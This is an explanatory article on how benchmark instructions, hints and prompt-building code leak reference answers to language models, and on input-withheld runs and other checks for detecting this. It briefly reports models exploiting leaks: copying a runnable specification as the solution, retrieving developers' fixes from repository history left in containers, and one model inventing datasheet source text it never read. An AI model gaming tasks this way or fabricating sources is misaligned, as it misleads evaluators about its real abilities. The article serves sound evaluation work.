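# When Task Instructions Give Away the Answer in Language Model Benchmarks

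## What it means for an instruction to leak the answer

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. Companies report benchmark scores when they release a language model, and users often choose between models based on those scores. Each task, or item, has four parts. The instruction describes what the model should do, and the input is what it should work on, such as a photograph, a document or a program. The benchmark's creators also hold a reference answer and apply a scoring rule that turns the model's output into a mark.

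The scoring rule for a question about a photograph may just compare two words, but coding benchmarks are more elaborate. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks whose input is a whole software repository, as it stood before its developers made some change. The reference answer is the developers' own change (the reference solution), and the scoring rule is a set of hidden tests that run on the model's code once the model has finished.

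A much smaller, invented item gives the model a short C program that a library uses to calculate fines. The program reads the number of days a book is late and prints a fine in cents: 10 cents a day for the first seven days and 25 cents a day after that, up to a maximum of 500. For a negative number it prints 0. It also prints 0 for anything above 10,000 days, because its author assumed such a number was a typing mistake. The model must translate the program into Rust, a newer language, and the scoring rule runs the result on twenty test values.

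Now suppose the item comes with one of two instructions. The short one is "Translate this C program into Rust." The long one adds a paragraph that describes everything the program does, including both rates, the cap, and the two cases that print 0. With the short instruction, the model has to read the C code and notice the odd rule about 10,000 days, but with the long one it can write the Rust program without opening the C file. The model may pass all twenty tests with either instruction.

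### What the score is supposed to show

Whether a score of twenty out of twenty means anything depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. Educational testing has come to understand validity in roughly this way. Under the *Standards* of the three main American testing bodies, as Shepard (2016) reports, validity depends on whether evidence and theory support a given interpretation of the scores for a given use. The psychologist Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity belongs to the meaning of the scores, not to the test itself. The fault in the long instruction is what he called "construct-irrelevant easiness," in which stray clues in a task let people answer correctly in ways unrelated to the ability being tested.

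Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, applied this framework to language models. They break a benchmark into a phenomenon (the ability of interest), a task that stands in for it, a metric, and a final claim. Of the 445 benchmark papers they reviewed, 53.4% offered some evidence that the score measures the phenomenon. For the library item, the claim would be "this model can translate C into Rust", and the long instruction weakens it. The same score would still support the claim that the model can write Rust from an English description. So the extra paragraph is a leak only relative to what the benchmark's creators say they are measuring.

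In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) define a task as valid when a model can solve it if and only if it has the target capability. The library item with its long instruction doesn't meet this definition, since a model that can't read C could still pass. It does meet a narrower definition from Dan and colleagues, who call a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes the tests and every other solution fails. The long instruction arguably meets that standard better than the short one, because it agrees with the tests on every detail. Dan and colleagues do treat leakage as a defect, but as a separate one. A benchmark's instructions and tests can therefore agree completely while the benchmark still measures the wrong thing.

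Specification leakage is detail in the instruction that lets a model produce the target output, or skip the hard part of producing it, without using the input. The term comes from *CLEVER*, a benchmark that Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025) built in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof that a program meets its formal specification. They saw that if Lean can run the specification, a model can copy it into the answer, and the proof becomes trivial. In one of their examples, the task is to decide whether a list is a palindrome whose sum stays under a limit. The specification contained that condition as a true-or-false expression, and GPT-4o copied it in as the program.

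The idea also applies to instructions in plain English. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) uses "over-specification" for task text that supplies part of the work a coding benchmark should measure. The opposite fault, under-specification, is leaving out something that the tests require and the model has no way to discover. Adding detail can fix under-specification or cause over-specification, and the score goes up in both cases, so a higher score after an edit to the instruction is poor evidence that the edit was fair.

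### Degrees of leakage

The crudest leak is an instruction that states the answer. For the library item, this would be the finished Rust function or a list of the expected outputs (10 days late, 145 cents; 30 days late, 500 cents). *WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026) shows a real case in which a task asks for a program to count the numbers below some threshold. The specification requires that the result minus a certain expression equal zero, and that the expression minus the result also equal zero. That expression is already a complete one-line program for the task, and the model returned it.

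An instruction can also list the steps of the solution: read one whole number, print 0 if it is negative or above 10,000, charge 10 cents for each of the first seven days, and so on. The model still has to write the Rust code, but it doesn't have to work out the steps from a problem description. Some of the instructions that Dan and colleagues examined described the reference solution file by file. One was to update the error handling around a specific decryption call in a specific function. Finding that spot in a large repository can be much of the work.

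Other instructions only narrow the candidates. "Take care with implausibly large values" doesn't reveal the 10,000-day rule, but it does suggest that there should be an upper limit, so the model only has to guess the value. If the wording of a multiple-choice question rules out two of four options, a model that guesses between the other two will be right half the time instead of a quarter of the time, which adds about 250 correct answers over a thousand such questions. This kind of leak is hard to find by reading, because no single sentence contains the answer.

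The last degree of leakage is a long instruction containing a description so complete that it replaces the input. Tadesse, d'Amorim and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Beyond Source Code*, although their aim was to get cleaner Rust, not to study leakage. They had a language model describe the behaviour of 300 small C programs, each under nine headings. The prompt banned code, variable names and any account of the program's internal structure. Models then wrote the Rust version from the C code alone, the description alone, or both. The test pass rate was 98.6% from the code alone and 95.3% from the description alone.

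The 95.3% is probably close to the highest score a description can produce. Tadesse and colleagues had first checked each description by having a model rebuild a C program from it. If the rebuilt program failed, they had the description revised, for up to three rounds, using the same tests that later scored the Rust. With unrevised descriptions, the stronger model, GPT-5.2, scored at most 86%. The programs were also short and self-contained, unlike most real C code. Even so, a translation benchmark that included such descriptions could hardly distinguish a model that reads C from one that doesn't.

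These descriptions contained no implementation detail, by design. People who write coding tasks often follow the rule "describe the behaviour, not the implementation", which is sensible for bug fixing, where the work is the implementation. But a large part of translation is working out the behaviour, and an instruction that follows the rule can reveal all of it.

### Where the test for leakage came from

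The obvious way to check for a leak is to withhold the input and see whether the model still succeeds (an input-withheld run). Researchers were doing this well before large language models. *Ask Your Neurons* (2015) reports 19.43% accuracy on questions about photographs for its best model with vision, and 17.15% for a version that ignored the photographs. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) describe the same weakness in a popular dataset. They credit Zhang and colleagues with spotting one reason for it: people wrote the questions while looking at the picture, so they asked whether there was a clock tower, for example, only when there was one. Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%. Natural language inference, where a model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, had the same problem. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and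 colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, and Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, each trained a classifier on the second sentence alone. On the large Stanford dataset, the two classifiers got 67% and 69% right, while always choosing the most common label gets 34%. Crowd workers who had to write a contradiction tended to use words like "nobody" and "never". For reading comprehension, Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, withheld the passage in some runs and the question in others. On one part of a children's book test, where the missing word was a verb, their question-only model beat the full one, 55.7% to 52.5%. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, the question-only model scored only 4, compared with 79.1 for the full model.

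The field kept the method from those years, but none of these results are evidence about current models. The early classifiers trained on thousands of items from the same dataset and learned that "never" predicted "contradiction". A reader who sees one such item without that training learns very little from the word. A current language model usually hasn't trained on the dataset either, or shouldn't have, so when it succeeds without the input, the clue must be readable in the item itself or come from somewhere else.

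### Other causes of an inflated score

A model can answer correctly without the input for several reasons. In *HumanVQA* (2026), vision models answered 960 multiple-choice items, scoring 57–94% with the image and 49–60% without it. The scores without the image include lucky guesses, but they could also reflect leaky questions, general knowledge or memory, and the scores alone can't separate these causes. It helps to compare two runs without the input, one with the full instruction and one with only the bare request. If specification leakage is the cause, the score drops when the detail is removed. For example, a model given the long library instruction and no C file passes, but with only "Translate this C program into Rust" and no file, it has nothing to translate.

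Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data. If a model could write out the 10,000-day rule given only the bare request and the program's name, the program must have been in its training data. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) applies this reasoning to SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software bugs. The model gets the bug report a piece at a time, from vague to specific, with no access to the repository. The experimenters record whether it can name the affected files, explain the logic of the fix or reproduce the changed lines. A model that reproduces the changed lines after the first vague pieces has memorized them, but if it does so only after the detailed pieces, the report itself may have supplied them. Answers that closely match published text are another sign of contamination. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) found that some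 model answers to questions about repositories matched the accepted answers on Stack Overflow, a programmers' forum, almost word for word. Dates also help distinguish the two problems, since contamination should fade for items written after a model's training data ends, while a leaky instruction gives away the answer to any model at any date.

General knowledge is harder to separate from a leak or from memorization. If the C program had decided whether a year is a leap year, its title would be enough to answer from, without any leak or memory of the program. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) distinguish answers that the question text gives away from answers that a model simply knows. When they gave five models only the text of questions about diagrams from the AI2D benchmark, average accuracy was 66.7%, but that figure combines both causes. One way to separate them is to change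 the input so that the usual answer is wrong, for example by using a green banana or a leap-year program with a deliberate mistake. A model that relies on what it knows will still answer "yellow" for the banana, while a leaky instruction updated to match the new input would lead it to answer "green". A contaminated model might also answer "yellow", so distinguishing memory from knowledge also requires a freshly written item about the same fact, where knowledge would still help but memory of the old item wouldn't.

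Sometimes the answer is available in the model's working environment. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) describes coding tasks whose containers still held the repository's later history, including the developers' fix. With that history removed, none of the eight models it compared scored higher than before, and the largest drop was 8 percentage points, for Opus 4.7. The sign of this kind of leak is that the same model, given the same instruction, scores lower in a clean environment. The log of the model's commands will often show it retrieving the answer. An input-withheld run can miss this cause entirely, because removing the repository also removes its history. The boundary with specification leakage isn't perfectly sharp. Models could find the fix because the task descriptions mentioned pull request numbers, which are harmless in themselves and pointed to the answer only because the history was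 there.

Finally, the tests may be too weak to reject wrong work. If all twenty test values for the library program lay between 1 and 7 days, a program that multiplies by ten would pass. This differs from a leak because the output is wrong, whereas a model that exploits a leaky instruction usually submits correct work. Submitting a deliberately wrong program can show whether the tests are too weak. Dan and colleagues describe a task about a new cache (a store for saved results) whose tests would pass a pair of functions, one that never finds anything and one that never saves anything. Zhu and colleagues call this a failure of outcome validity, because a pass no longer shows that the model completed the task.

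Reviewers seem to find leakage the hardest of these faults to judge. Dan and colleagues repaired or discarded 480 of the 731 tasks in the original SWE-Bench Pro, and gave leakage as the main fault in 22 of them and insufficient tests in 34. Before that, their engineers had reviewed every warning from two automated audits and dismissed the ones against 45 tasks. Of the dismissed warnings, 26 were for leaked solutions, more than for any other fault. The audits had treated wordy requirement sections as a sign of leakage, but an instruction can be wordy without giving away any of the solution.

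## How answers get into instructions

Most leaks are accidental. Part of the answer ends up in the instruction because an author tried to be helpful or fair, or because code sent the model more than anyone intended.

### Tasks written like prompts

People who use language models a lot learn that prompts work better when they repeat the important points, add examples, warn about likely mistakes and spell out the steps. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026) argues that most people write benchmark tasks the same way, and that they shouldn't, because a benchmark should test whether the model can succeed rather than help it succeed. Bercovich has written and reviewed tasks since August 2025 for Terminal Bench, a benchmark in which models work at a computer's command line.

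The most common problem Bercovich sees is an instruction that a language model wrote and the task author submitted unchanged. He finds these easy to recognize because they are wordy, have too much structure and read as if someone wanted to maximize the model's chance of success. Human authors often make the related mistake of telling the model how to solve the problem instead of what the result should be. He particularly dislikes explanations of what might go wrong. In the library item, such an explanation might be, "Remember to keep the special case for very large numbers." This would be a helpful reminder to a colleague, but it gives away the hardest part of the task, which is noticing that case.

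In his own example of a short instruction for a hard task, the model must install Windows XP on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside the real one. The instruction gives the location of the installation disc image, the name of the administrator account, a way to get the licence key and a few settings for viewing the machine remotely. It also requires the machine to be running and showing the login screen at the end.

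The instruction leaves out nearly everything that makes the task difficult. The Windows XP installer opens windows that wait for someone to click, and the task fails if even one appears. So the model has to take the disc image apart, add a file that answers every question in advance and scripts that create the user account, and rebuild the image so it still boots. Then it has to watch the virtual disk grow for 30 to 60 minutes to tell when the installation has finished, shut the machine down, and restart it without the disc. If Bercovich had listed these steps, the task would mainly have measured whether a model can follow them. Several of the details he did include correspond to things his tests check. For example, the tests search the virtual disk for the new account's picture and compare a screenshot with a reference image of the login screen. The task is not in Terminal Bench 1.0 because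 it took too long to run.

Bercovich bases this advice on experience and doesn't measure how much a wordy instruction raises scores. He also says that his opinion is "likely stronger than the median TBench reviewer." He wants short instructions mainly because he thinks every extra word can add an ambiguity or a requirement that the tests don't check, more than because of leakage. Long instructions can even lower scores, for example when a capable model fails because it put a dollar sign in a field that should hold only a number.

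Length is therefore a poor warning sign. A better one is a sentence about method, such as one that names a tool, gives an order of steps or warns of a pitfall, in a task whose tests check only the result. Bercovich, in *What Makes a Good Terminal Bench Task*, a shorter version of his advice for the benchmark's website, calls a task with too much instruction of this kind a "guided tutorial."

### Hints that make hidden tests fair

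Bercovich could write his tests to fit his instruction, but benchmarks built from real repositories usually use tests that the project's developers wrote for their own code. Those tests call functions by name. If the developers put a new feature in a function called `stage_from_google_books`, a model that builds the same feature under another name will fail the tests that call it, and it could not have learned the name from the old repository. The problem is common. *Doc2Feat-Bench* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), earlier called NoCode-bench, collected 634 tasks that add a feature to existing software. In 276 of them, running the new tests on the old code gave the kind of error that a missing module or attribute causes.

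Benchmark developers can discard such tasks or add a hint with the information the model has no way to discover. A person or program has to read the reference solution or the hidden tests to produce the hint, and the hint can easily include more than a name. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) used hints written by people. Jiang and colleagues extracted theirs automatically, as did *FEA-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

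| Benchmark | What the hint adds | Who or what produces it | Which files it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Requirements, plus an interface section where needed | People | The reference solution and the hidden tests |
| FEA-Bench, brief | Signatures of new functions and classes | A parser | Python files in the reference solution |
| FEA-Bench, detailed | Signatures, docstrings and changes to non-Python files | A parser | All files in the reference solution |
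| Doc2Feat-Bench | Names only, and optional | A program that compares files | Files that the reference solution and the tests change |

A signature is the line that gives a function's name and arguments, and a docstring is a short description that developers write inside the code.

Each SWE-Bench Pro task begins with a problem statement in the style of a bug report or feature request. The original record often has too little detail to use. One commit message reads only "enable vCard v4.0 contact import (close #1328)", so a writer turned it into a full report with steps to reproduce the problem and the expected behaviour. The writers then add requirements based on the tests and the reference solution. For example, if a test checks for an exact error message, the requirements include that message. The interface section lists the public functions and classes that the reference solution creates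 or changes. Answers can also leak without benchmark authors adding anything, because some real bug reports already contain the fix.

Deng and colleagues print one task in full. The task is to add Google Books as a backup source of book data for Open Library, a project that aims to have a web page for every published book. Some of the eight requirements supply facts that a model couldn't guess, such as the exact form of a web address and the rule that the server should turn to Google Books only if two settings in the request are both on. But the requirements also name four files that need changes. One requirement is that the list `STAGED_SOURCES`, in a particular file, must include `google_books`, which is practically the edit itself. The interface section adds that a class for Amazon lookups collects up to ten identifiers and processes them together. The tests may need the class's name,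 but the feature request doesn't specify how to organize the Amazon code.

Deng and colleagues write that their requirements "don't leak solutions." The Open Library requirements don't quote code from the reference solution, but they do reveal where to make the changes and some of the developers' design. Much of this detail is fair because Deng and colleagues claim only to measure whether a model can implement a change when given significant details, not whether it can resolve ambiguity. The score therefore doesn't show that a model can work from an ordinary feature request.

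Dan and colleagues later found that overly wordy requirement sections often transcribed the reference solution. The warning sign is therefore a list of requirements that covers the same files and changes as that solution. Its writer may have been describing the solution in front of them instead of the behaviour that the tests check.

FEA-Bench, which has 1,401 tasks, uses a parser to list every new function and class, instead of a human writer who might be tempted to explain the solution. The parser compares the Python files before and after the reference solution, but it doesn't distinguish functions that the tests use from those that only reflect how the developers divided up their code. The average task adds between four and five functions, so even the brief hint shows how the developers broke the problem into parts. The detailed hint adds docstrings that describe what each part does.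 The model also always receives the files where the new code belongs.

Li and colleagues call the task "semi-guided". They report that the average reference solution edits 128.5 lines, of which 87.1 belong to new functions and classes identified in the hint. The model still has to write those lines, and it has to work out the other 41.4 on its own.

Jiang and colleagues reveal less. Their task description is the change that the developers made to the project's public documentation. To find the names a model would be missing, a program collects the names of files, classes, functions and attributes in the code files before the change (F) and after it (F′). It does the same for the test files (T and T′). If D stands for the names already in the documentation change, the hint is

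(F′ − F) ∩ (T′ − T) − D

The hint contains only names that are new in both the code and the tests and that the documentation doesn't mention, without arguments, descriptions or docstrings. Jiang and colleagues offer the benchmark both with and without these names, so users can decide how much leakage to tolerate. They also mask pull request numbers and web addresses in the documentation, because these could lead a model to the finished code or help it reproduce code it has memorized.

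The rule still lets through some names that the tests don't depend on. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* points out that a name can be new in both places without being defined in one and used in the other, as happens with general imports. On the same 131 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the Doc2Feat-Bench rule selected an average of 4.8 names per task and the FEA-Bench rule selected 7.7. When a program extracts the hints, the warning sign is a name that no hidden test needs, because it can't prevent an unfair failure but can reveal a design choice the model should have made itself.

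### Grading data copied into the prompt

An answer can also leak when the instruction itself is written correctly. A benchmark may store each item's question, reference answer and grading rules in one record, which a short program turns into the message the model receives. For the library item, the record might contain the translation request, the C file and the twenty test values with their correct fines. If the program copies the whole record into the message, the model gets the answers too, and someone who proofreads only the translation request won't notice.

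In *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, Ye and Lin (2026) describe how answers got into instructions in their own benchmark at the chipmaker Infineon. The agent they were testing, a model that calls software tools, looks up values in datasheets, the technical documents that manufacturers publish for electronic parts. The benchmark has 25 items about a barometer, a light sensor and a current sensor. The grader checks each answer for required text, usually a number and its unit.

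Late in development, a code review found two leaks. The program that built the prompt was copying each item's entire record into the message sent to the model. That record included the page of the datasheet, the exact source text, the text that the answer had to contain, the correct value and the tolerance for scoring it.

The other leak was in a free-text field that described each item. The people who prepared the items had paraphrased the answers there. Most of the descriptions gave away the number, and several also gave away the page. Fixing the program alone would not have removed this leak, because the model was supposed to see the description.

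Ye and Lin replaced the copying with a list of the fields the model is allowed to see. This is safer than a list of fields to remove, since a new field stays hidden until someone adds it to the list. They also made both of their prompt-building programs use the same code for this step, rewrote the leaking descriptions, and reworded one item whose stated operating condition happened to equal its answer. Twelve automated tests now check that the fix stays in place.

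Ye and Lin re-ran the full set on 18 May 2026, and again on 20 May after correcting a separate problem with how requests reached the models. The final agent results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 come from a later run on 5 June, and those for Qwen3.6-27B from one on 21 and 22 May. Claude and GPT-5.1 each got all 25 items right in all three repeats. Qwen got 23, 19 and 15, which Ye and Lin attribute mostly to the software serving the model.

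All of these results date from after the fix, so they don't show how much the leak had raised scores. Claude and GPT-5.1 evidently didn't need the leaked answers, since they still got full marks without them. But before the fix, a model could have scored just as well without looking at a datasheet. During development, an earlier Qwen model gave correct values for every item without opening any datasheets, and it made up source text to go with them. Ye and Lin trace this to an output setting that stopped the model from calling its tools. It is unclear whether the leaked prompt supplied the values. In any benchmark, though, correct answers from a model that never opened the input are a strong warning sign. A more direct check is to save the complete message the model receives and search it for the reference answer.

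A re-run also can't undo decisions made while the answers were leaking. Ye and Lin had settled the items, the required text and the minimum confidence for a pass between 5 and 12 May, before they corrected the prompt. If they had chosen a threshold because leaky runs passed it, the threshold would still be wrong after the re-run. They asked a second annotator, who hadn't seen the required text or any results, to work out the required text again from the datasheets. After allowing for differences in notation, the annotator's version matched theirs on 21 of the 25 items and differed on two, and the annotator left the other two unanswered. One difference was the same quantity in another unit, and the other was the annotator's mistake. They also tried to check the confidence thresholds, but failed because the annotator's guide was ambiguous.

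An early version of the guide also gave away four answers. Ye and Lin corrected it before the work began, but the corrected version still used "1.7" as an example of number formatting, and 1.7 was part of the required text for one item.

### Questions from a model that has seen the answer

Authors who need many questions often have a language model write them. One way is to show the model a document and the correct answer, and ask for a question that leads from one to the other. People who wrote questions while looking at a photograph tended to ask about a clock tower only if there was one. Similarly, the answer in a language model's prompt affects how it words the question. The model has also been asked for a question with one particular answer, and the easiest way to rule out other answers is to add detail about the right one.

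Suppose a medical report says that a patient developed a rash after taking a new drug. Someone who didn't know about the rash would ask, "What side effects did the patient have?" A model that had seen the answer might ask, "What skin reaction did the patient develop?" The second question doesn't contain the word "rash," but it rules out most other answers.

Sharif, Vosoughi and Singh (2026) had to guard against this problem in *Improving Information Extraction with Learned Queries*, although their goal was to find better questions, not to build a benchmark. They gave a model a medical document, a type of information to find (such as adverse drug reactions) and the correct answers, and had it write a list of questions. Another model answered the questions from the document. A language model then revised the list, adding questions about whatever the answering model had missed. Because the question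 writer could see the answers, the researchers had a language model check the questions for leaks in every round and rewrite any that gave something away.

Even with the filter, answering models scored much higher when the model writing the questions had seen the answers. On full-length case reports, five answering models averaged an F1 score of 54.6 out of 100 with questions from a model that hadn't seen the answers, and 87.2 with filtered and revised questions from the same model after it had seen them. (F1 falls for both missed answers and wrong extra ones.) Leakage doesn't explain the whole gap. The questions written without the answers led the answering models to give many wrong extra answers, so they scored lower than they did with no questions at all, when they averaged 63.3.

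But a filter that looks for the wording of the answers can miss instructions that hint at them in other words. In one example from Sharif and colleagues, a patient has four bad reactions to the antidepressant paroxetine. Asking one general question turns up two of them, while asking a list of questions about different kinds of symptom turns up all four. A writer who knows the answers can choose which kinds to ask about without using any words from the answers. Such questions are useful for getting information out of medical records, but in a benchmark they would give the model part of what it is supposed to find by reading.

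Selection can make the problem worse. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes prompts by following guidelines that an automatic process improves. Even before the process began, some of the prompts overlapped heavily with the reference answer, unlike well-specified prompts from human users. None of the guidelines told the model to copy the answer, but the process still overvalued guidelines that led to accidental leaks. The same could happen to a benchmark author who keeps only the questions that a test model answers correctly.

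*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes a simple precaution against leaked answers. In its method for generating command-line tasks, every generation prompt forbids the model to reveal the algorithm, the approach or any code that solves the problem. This probably helps, but a ban seems weak on its own because the prompt-writing model leaked answers without anyone asking it to.

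A safer approach is to hide the answer from the model that writes the questions. In *GroundEval* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents can recover evidence, that model sees only surface details such as the person involved, the date, the type of event and the style of phrasing. A separate check rejects any question that contains the text of the answer, an identifier for the evidence or a phrase that suggests the answer. If the model keeps failing the check, the system uses a fixed template instead. When the question writer did see the answer, searching for words that the question and answer share will catch the obvious leaks. Other leaks are easier to spot by asking whether someone who didn't know the answer could have thought of such a specific question.

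## Testing for leakage by withholding the input: questions with short answers

Reading each question for suspicious detail works for a few dozen items. With hundreds, it is quicker to start with an input-withheld run and read the questions that a model still gets right. The check is simplest when the answer is an option letter, a number or a sentence or two, because the same scoring rule works with or without the input. (Tasks that ask for a program or a long document need a different version of the check.)

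### Running the test

Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions about photographs, each with four options. Its author removes the photographs and keeps the wording, options, settings and scoring the same. If the author also tidied the instruction or changed the scoring program, a drop in the score could come from that change rather than from the missing photographs.

Many models decline to answer when the photograph is missing. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, so a benchmark with many leaky questions can appear to have no leakage. Adding "give your best guess if anything is missing" to the prompt would help, but the author should add it to both runs so that the photographs remain the only difference between them.

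The model should be the strongest one available, because a weak model can miss a clue that a stronger one will use. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared three sizes of one vision model on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, and found that using a larger language model raised the score more than seeing the images did. But a stronger model also knows more, so more of its correct answers will come from knowledge rather than leaks.

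Answers vary from run to run, so the author should ask each question several times. A model that picks evenly among four options has a 1 in 64 chance of getting a given question right three times in a row, so it would do this on about three of the 200 questions. Real models are often biased toward one option, so a lucky guess can repeat too. Shuffling the options between repeats helps if the bias is toward a letter such as C, but not if it is toward the text of one answer. Two hundred questions asked eight times are still a sample of 200, so the author should average the repeats for each question before calculating the uncertainty of the total score.

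The next step is to compare the score with chance, which is 25% only if every question has four options. Many questions in CV-Bench, a test of visual skills such as judging depth, have fewer options, and random guessing would score 41.8%. GPT-4o scored 44.8% without the images, only three points above chance. A model can also beat chance by always giving the same answer. If the right answer is C on 40% of the questions, a model that always answers C will score 40%, so the author should also compare the score with that of the best constant answer.

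Finally, someone has to read the questions the model got right, starting with those it got right every time. The score doesn't show why a question was answerable, but a reader may notice that only one option fits the question's grammar, or that an adjective rules out the other three.

### What 92 out of 200 means

Say the model answers 92 of the 200 questions correctly without the photographs, or 46%. Pure guessing would give about 50 correct, and luck would rarely move that by more than 12 in either direction, so 92 is far too many to be luck. The usual 95% confidence interval is

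0.46 ± 1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 / 200) = 0.46 ± 0.07

or roughly 39% to 53%. The interval reflects the limited number of questions. It doesn't cover the choice of model, and a different model might score outside it.

Some of the 92 correct answers will be lucky guesses. The standard correction subtracts the chance score and divides by the room left above chance:

(0.46 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.28

By this estimate, the model could answer 56 of the questions without guessing. It guessed on the other 144 and got a quarter of them (36) right, for a total of 92 correct answers. Applying the same correction to both ends of the interval gives a range of about 19% to 37%.

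The correction assumes that the model either identifies the answer to a question or guesses evenly among all four options. But many leaks only narrow the options. Suppose the wording ruled out two of the four on 168 of the questions, and the model guessed blindly on the other 32. It would get about 84 of the first group and 8 of the second right, for the same total of 92. So the same score could come from 56 questions that give the answer away completely or from 168 that rule out two options. The 0.28 is still useful for comparing benchmarks with different numbers of options, but it isn't the share of questions that leak.

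### What such runs have found

Yuan and colleagues, whose 66.7% for AI2D was mentioned earlier, ran this test in 2026 on 23,250 questions from 18 image benchmarks, collecting eight responses per question from each of five models, all from different companies. Accuracy was highest on AI2D. On MMMU, which is supposed to test expert knowledge together with images, it was 51.2%. Most of the five models were small and cheap, such as GPT-5-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the best models would probably have scored higher.

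Yuan and colleagues didn't measure leaky wording or options separately from general knowledge, so these figures don't show how common careless writing is. For example, a question about which animal in a food web eats grass may be answerable from general knowledge without the diagram, even if its wording doesn't hint at the answer.

They counted a question as answerable from its text if the five models' average accuracy was above 50%, or above 80% for yes/no questions. This was true of 9,465 questions (40.7%), which they dropped from their own benchmark. Some of these probably qualified by luck, because one model's eight responses aren't independent guesses. In the extreme case, each model would choose the same option all eight times, and a four-option question would count as answerable if at least three of the five models' choices happened to be right. That would happen for about one question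 in ten if the models chose independently, and one in four if they all chose the same option. Both rates are well below 40.7%, so luck can't be the main explanation.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, got a very different result. Their benchmark has 522 tasks about photographs and video clips, and each requires a judgement that people make easily, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. Models answer in their own words. Another model marks the answers against a list of required points, without seeing the photograph or clip. The best of the 25 models, GPT-6-astra, scored 53.6% with the photographs and clips and 6.6% without them.

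GPT-6-astra attempted each task three times. Without the media, it passed 67 tasks at least once, but only 4 of them all three times. Guo and colleagues attribute most of the passes to luck on questions with two possible answers. For example, one task asks whether a person in a rowboat passed in front of another boat or behind it. The model correctly answered "behind" once, then gave a different answer on the other two attempts.

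Their numbers fit this explanation quite well. A score of 6.6% means about 103 successful attempts. The model passed 67 tasks at least once, including 4 that it passed all three times, so it must have passed about 35 once and 28 twice. If it had a 50% chance of passing on each attempt at 77 tasks and failed all the others, it would have passed about 29 once, 29 twice and 10 three times. There is no sign of a large group of questions that the model could reliably answer without seeing the input.

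However, this run may have differed from the ordinary runs in more than the missing media. Guo and colleagues write that they held everything else fixed, but the system prompt they print for this run includes an instruction not to guess if information is lacking. None of the prompts they print for the ordinary runs has such a line. A model that followed it would decline many questions that it had a fair chance of answering correctly. This hardly affects their main point, that the tasks require the photographs and clips. It matters more for finding leaks, because a model following the instruction wouldn't act on a clue that only makes one answer more likely.

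One task with such a clue asks what recent physical process created the muddy channel that rescue workers are clearing, and what visible evidence supports the conclusion. Without the photograph, the model answered that a flash flood or a flow of mud and debris had scoured the channel, and it listed evidence including exposed roots, uprooted trees and broken logs. The answer passed. As Guo and colleagues point out, the words "muddy channel" and "rescue workers" narrow down the process before anyone looks at the picture, and the invented evidence happened to match.

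This task failed at least one of its other two attempts, so an author who read only the 4 tasks that passed every time would have missed it. Consistent success is a good way to decide what to read first, but when only 67 tasks passed at all, it makes sense to read all 67.

Models can score well without the input even on questions that people have checked carefully. *VMMU* (Dang, Vo and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,548 multiple-choice questions from Vietnamese school-leaving exams, driving tests and IQ tests, chosen to require a picture. A language model and then human checkers labelled 92.7% of them as unanswerable from the text alone. Yet five commercial models averaged 51.5% with only the text, compared with 25.9% for random guessing and 72.7% with the pictures. The best of them, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 64.0% without the pictures.

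The labels and the scores can both be right, because the checkers asked only whether the text determines the answer. Often it doesn't, but text that narrows the answer to two options still helps a model a great deal. People who check questions one at a time tend to overlook this.

To find out where the correct answers came from, Dang and colleagues sorted the picture-free responses of two models. In 78% of its responses, Gemini 3 Pro eliminated implausible options or applied knowledge of the subject, and 68% of those responses were correct. They conclude that the scores reflect ordinary exam technique rather than contamination. Their evidence on contamination is suggestive but limited. In Gemini's case, 253 responses included a claim to remember the question, but only 56 of these matched the original exam source, and 54% of the 253 were correct. Such claims are evidently unreliable, and a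 model may also use memorized material without mentioning it, which this check can't detect.

"Exam technique" also covers both ruling out three absurd options and knowing relevant facts, such as the geography of Vietnam. A benchmark author would want to separate these, because only the first is a fault in the options, which the author can fix by writing better ones. Models may have used clues even in responses that looked like guesses. Claude Sonnet 4.0 was right in 36.3% of the responses that Dang and colleagues classed as random guessing, well above the benchmark's overall chance level.

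### Separating a leak from what the model knows

To find out how much of a score comes from the wording, the author can compare the detailed instruction with a minimal one, as with the C program earlier. For the muddy channel, the minimal instruction might be "What happened here, and how can you tell?" Any answer options stay the same. Each instruction is run with and without the input, which makes four runs. The invented results below continue the 200-question example.

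| | With the photographs | Without the photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed instruction | 168 correct (84%) | 92 correct (46%) |
| Minimal instruction | 156 correct (78%) | 62 correct (31%) |

The run with the minimal instruction and no photographs is the most informative of the four. The model sees only the question and four options, so anything it scores above chance must come from what it knows, what it has memorized or the options themselves. It gets 62 right when guessing would give 50, which is at the edge of what luck could explain. Adding the detail to the instruction produces another 30 correct answers, for a score of 46%. If the minimal version had also scored 46%, the detail would not have been the cause, and the author would have to look elsewhere.

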